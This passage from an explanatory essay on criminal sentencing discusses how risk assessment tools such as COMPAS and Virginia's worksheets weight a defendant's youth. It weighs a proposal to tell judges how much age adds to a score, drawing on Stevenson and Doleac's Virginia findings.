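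Some of the worry remains at bail, because a judge might let a low opinion of someone's character affect the decision even though it should not. The weight on age might also be wrong, but correcting it would not necessarily help the young. In the federal post-conviction tool, young age adds at most 2 of 18 points, and according to a research summary from Palo Alto University, the tool underestimates reoffending by younger offenders and overestimates it for older ones.

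### Mental illness, addiction and poverty

Stevenson and Slobogin extend their argument to other facts that raise predicted risk but may lower blame. Mental illness is the clearest example, because courts already treat it as mitigating. Addiction is harder to classify. It predicts reoffending, but a judge could also see it as a partial excuse, and a few states still allow voluntary intoxication as a defence. Unemployment, poor education and a bad neighbourhood are also hard to classify, because how far they excuse a crime depends on how much control the judge thinks people have over them. Some scholars have proposed a "rotten social background" defence for the most deprived defendants. Stevenson and Slobogin leave these cases open, but argue that judges should know when such facts raise a score.

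Unlike youth, criminal history usually raises both risk and blame. A judge who takes a high score based on criminal history as a sign of bad character is at least not treating a reason for leniency as a reason for punishment. Stevenson and Slobogin put gang membership and failure to complete a rehabilitation programme in the same group, though they call these examples more contentious. Age at first adjudication, an input to the COMPAS violence score, is harder to classify. It looks like criminal history, but it raises the score of someone who first got into trouble at thirteen, an age at which the law assigns less blame.

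### A case against counting youth at all

Stevenson and Slobogin would let judges who know how much weight a risk score gives to age decide what to do about it. *Young and Dangerous* goes further, arguing that a sentencing tool should not count youth against a defendant even if the prediction is accurate and the judge knows exactly how much youth adds to the score.

Stevenson and Slobogin base their argument largely on history. The common law had a defence of infancy by the fourteenth century, and for some misdemeanours it covered people up to 21. Illinois opened the first juvenile court in 1899, and all but two states had followed little more than a decade later. Stevenson and Slobogin treat the late 1980s and the 1990s as the one exception, when politicians and the news media warned of teenage "superpredators" and states sent many more minors to adult prisons. Juvenile crime fell instead,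 and John DiIulio, the social scientist who had popularised the term, later joined a Supreme Court brief that called the predictions wrong. They conclude that American law punishes young people mainly according to how blameworthy they are and with the aim of reforming them, while risk assessment tools only identify whom to lock up.

This history is a better argument for leniency than for a ban. Most of it concerns people under 18, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to extend *Miller* to people who were 18 at the time of their crimes. The comment replies that the traits behind the leniency last into the twenties. That is true, but *Johnson v. Texas* and the studies that Wu and Spohn reviewed show that the law's treatment of young adults is far from settled. *Young and Dangerous* also concedes that courts can, and perhaps should, lock up young offenders who pose a significant danger.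 It is hard to see why a judge may consider that danger but not one of the best predictors of it. A footnote raises a more practical objection to long sentences based on a score: most tools predict only one to three years ahead.

Removing age from a risk tool might not remove the influence of age, because age also affects the answers to other questions. *Young and Dangerous* describes a version of Virginia's worksheet for nonviolent offenders that adds 13 points for being under 30 and 9 for not having worked regularly in the two years before arrest. *Young and Dangerous* calls this double counting, since many young people are at school and nobody expects them to have steady jobs. The two items together add 22 points, and offenders with 39 or more do not get a recommendation for a punishment other than prison.

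Whether this counts youth twice depends on how the designers set the points. If they estimated both weights together, there is no statistical double counting, because the 9 points reflect how much more often people without steady work reoffend than people of the same age who have it. But using the same weight for everyone can still be unfair to the young. A 35-year-old who has been out of work for two years and a 19-year-old who has just left school could both get 9 points, though lacking a steady job is probably a much weaker sign that the 19-year-old will reoffend.

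## Would telling judges about the weight of age solve the problem?

Stevenson and Slobogin want judges to receive a short explanation with every risk score of what produced it. For long or secret tools, the report would give the score and name the three factors that contributed most to it. For tools with about a dozen inputs or fewer, it could list the points that each of the defendant's characteristics added and highlight the largest. The scoring would not change. A judge who learned that a high score came mostly from age could still decide that the defendant was dangerous, but would have less reason to treat the score as a judgment of his character.

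A company could provide this much without publishing its whole formula. If it refused, Stevenson and Slobogin think courts should compel it under due process or the right of confrontation, though they don't set out the legal arguments. After *Loomis*, a due process claim would probably be hard to win, at least in Wisconsin, where the court thought it enough that a defendant could check his own answers. If courts didn't compel disclosure, states could build their own tools, as Pennsylvania has.

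The proposal fits the way courts have defended risk scores. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the high courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted scores at sentencing because judges decide how much weight to give them. A judge probably can't do that well without knowing what the score already includes.

Equivant's published list of inputs doesn't meet this need. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that a judge who reads such a list will see age as one factor among several and think no more about it. They point to Virginia, where the scoring sheets are public. In a survey of judges there, 29% called themselves "very familiar" with the state's tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. These answers concern the tool as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence of what judges know about age.

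### Writing the notice

On Virginia's 2017 worksheet for drug offenders, being 18 rather than 50 adds 8 points, and three adult felony convictions add 5. A good notice for an 18-year-old might state that his age adds 8 points compared with a 50-year-old, which is more than three adult felony convictions would add. A judge who read that would find it hard to take his score as a sign of a bad past.

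But the 8 points come from comparing him with a 50-year-old. Compared with another 18-year-old, his age adds nothing. Any ranking of the "most influential" factors needs a comparison person, and Stevenson and Slobogin say only that the best method depends on the tool and the context. Rudin and colleagues estimate that being 18 adds about 1.9 points to the raw COMPAS violence score compared with being 40, but only 0.4 compared with being 20. A company that wanted to play down age could pick a young person for the comparison.

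The ranking also depends on how the designers divide the inputs. If a tool splits criminal record into five items but has only one for age, age may rank first even when the record as a whole adds more points. Grouping the items would help, but someone would have to decide whether age at first arrest counts as age or as criminal record.

The sample notices in the article show how easily such a notice can be wrong. James's would list his age, his pending charge and his failure to appear in court. Carl's would list his current violent charge, his violent convictions and his time in prison. But the COMPAS violence score leaves out the current charge, according to the company's guide, so Carl's notice would attribute his score partly to something that had no effect on it. Stevenson and Slobogin were only illustrating the idea, but only someone who has the formula can write an accurate notice.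 They also suggest telling judges that age accounts for almost 60% of the variation in some scores, but that figure would be a poor guide to any one defendant's score.

It would be clearer to tell the judge what the same person would score at a different age. Northpointe's example of the 51-year-old man comes close, though it also changes his age at first arrest. The company could print a similar comparison on every report, changing only the defendant's current age. Enough of these comparisons would let outsiders work out the weight of age, which the company may not want.

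Even an accurate notice could backfire. If it gives age as the main reason for a high score, a judge might start to think of youth as a danger, much as risk information seems to have done with poverty in the experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan. Stevenson and Slobogin would probably accept that result if the judge reached it knowingly, since they leave the balancing to judges, but the young defendant would be no better off.

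A notice about weights also would not show the judge what the score measures. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes, so its scores partly reflect whom the police arrest. They focus mainly on race, but if police arrest young people more readily than older people for the same conduct, part of the weight on age comes from policing, and the notice would not show that.

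### What happened in Virginia

The best evidence on how judges combine youth with a risk score comes from *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), a later study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, an economist then at Texas A&M University. It examined what happened after July 2002, when Virginia introduced a statewide risk assessment tool for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. The state needed prison space because it had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, the aim was to divert the 25% of prison-bound drug and property offenders who posed the lowest risk.

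The tool predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years. It added 13 points for being under 30, more than the 9 it added for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. If the total fell below a cutoff, the official who filled in the form ticked a box on its cover marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", meaning probation or a shorter term in jail. Otherwise the official left the box empty. The score was on a later page.

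Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups were alike in age, record and recommended sentence, so any jump in punishment at the cutoff was probably due to whether the tool recommended diversion. Defendants who narrowly missed that recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. So the tool had some influence, although judges followed its recommendations for diversion only 44% of the time.

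They then compared sentences before and after July 2002, using defendants the tool did not cover to account for other changes over time. Overall, the tool did not change the share of defendants locked up or the average sentence, and they found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

The results for young people were different. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the before-and-after comparison separately for defendants under 23 and older defendants, and measured how much the gap between the two groups changed. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. For the published version, which appeared in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, gave a similar comparison with "young" defined as under 30. The table shows the change for young defendants relative to older ones.

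| Group and version | Jail or prison | Sentence length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 23, actual (2019) | +4 points | +12% |
| Under 23, if judges had followed the tool (2019) | +15 points | +53% |
| Under 30, actual (appendix) | +3.5 points | +11% |
| Under 30, if judges had followed the tool (appendix) | +9 points | +33% |

The 53% figure comes from the introduction to the 2019 version, whose results section gives about 45%. The 4-point estimate is steadier, staying between 4 and 5 in the appendix whether the data cover two, six or eight years.

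The actual gap grew because young people's sentences got longer. The appendix shows that older defendants' sentences barely changed, while the average for defendants under 23 rose by nearly a month, from about nine months. Stevenson and Slobogin had feared this kind of harm.

The simulated gap between young and old is easier to misread, because it can widen even when nobody serves longer. In one simulation, every low-risk defendant goes free and everyone else keeps their actual sentence. The share of defendants locked up falls by 19 points, but the gap widens by 12 points because more of the older defendants are low-risk. Rough arithmetic suggests that incarceration would fall by about 10 points among the young and by more than 20 among everyone else. The gap widens further in simulations that also remove the leniency judges showed to young people with high scores.

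So judges protected some young defendants from the tool, but not all. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted longer sentences for youth as a drawback of strict adherence and less incarceration as a benefit. Some of those who would have benefited were young, such as a low-risk 20-year-old whose judge ignored a recommendation to divert him.

Still, the judges did treat youth as a reason for leniency. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison. Their sentences were also about a quarter shorter than those of older people with the same score, according to the appendix. Judges were less lenient with Black defendants, whose sentences were at least 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023),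 a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black.

The score made sentencing harsher for young defendants, but it didn't stop judges from treating youth as a reason for leniency, and both findings bear on the disclosure proposal. The study cannot show whether the longer sentences came from blame or from fear of future crime. Virginia is also a weak test of the worry about character, because an empty box is much less damning than the words "high risk of violence".

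The study also did not test disclosure, because Stevenson and Doleac did not vary what judges knew about the weight of age. Virginia's judges received the completed worksheets and could turn to the score. Perhaps few looked, which would support the case for putting the weight of age on the cover. Or perhaps they knew that youth raised the score and gave longer sentences anyway, and then a notice would change little. Many judges may not have cared either way. In the survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics".

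A notice to the judge might also come too late. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the risk result while they negotiated. Stevenson and Doleac's contacts said that stipulated sentences were common, so in many cases the notice would have to reach the prosecutor and defence lawyer to make a difference.

Explaining risk scores to judges may not prevent much harm, because the scores may change few sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, giving judges the Public Safety Assessment made no significant difference to how often their decisions proved too strict or too lenient. But these studies mostly compare decisions made with and without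 a score. To test the proposal, researchers would have to give some judges a bare score and others the same score with an explanation, in cases where youth is the main reason the score is high.

### Other remedies

Taking age out of the tool is the most obvious alternative, but it would make the predictions worse. Stevenson and Doleac cite a study in which a rule based only on age and past failures to appear predicted missed court dates about as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs. Removing age would also enlarge the error that Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp found in 2017 in the federal post-conviction tool, which already underestimates reoffending by the young. A state might accept less accurate scores to treat the young more gently, but it would also give older people higher scores than their risk warrants.

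Virginia removed the social and economic inputs from its tool in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed sentences, racial gaps or reoffending. The revised tool still counted age, as the 2017 drug worksheet shows. Slobogin has argued that such factors belong in a tool only if they contribute significantly to the score. Age would pass that test because it contributes so much.

Another option is to use scores only to keep low-risk people out of prison. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders was designed to work this way, since it could recommend only lighter sentences, but it still hurt young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that judges responded to the absence of a recommendation as much as to a recommendation. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia judges in the California Law Review, found that 46% of eligible offenders scored as low-risk in 2016, which left more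 than half without a recommendation for a lighter sentence.

Making diversion automatic for low-risk people would deal with part of this, because judges could no longer ignore the recommendation. The simulation suggests that fewer young people would go to prison, but the gap between them and older defendants would grow. The option should appeal to anyone who mainly wants fewer young people locked up, though those who think young defendants should get lighter sentences than older ones will object to it.

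Section 3051(f) of California's Penal Code, which covers parole hearings for people who offended when young, requires risk assessment instruments to take the diminished culpability of youths into consideration. It is not obvious how a score could do that, because being less to blame does not make a person less likely to reoffend. A tool that subtracted points for lower culpability would no longer be estimating risk. If a judge or parole board then made its own allowance for youth, youth would be counted twice in the young person's favour. It would be cleaner for the assessor to leave the estimate alone and write about culpability separately.

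Slobogin has remained hopeful about risk tools. In *Just Algorithms* (2021), he argued that well-designed ones could help states imprison fewer people. Stevenson, writing with Doleac, was more sceptical and concluded that such tools are unlikely to lead to reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. In Virginia, such a penalty would have made judges free more low-risk people, but it could also have discouraged them from being lenient with young people who had high scores.
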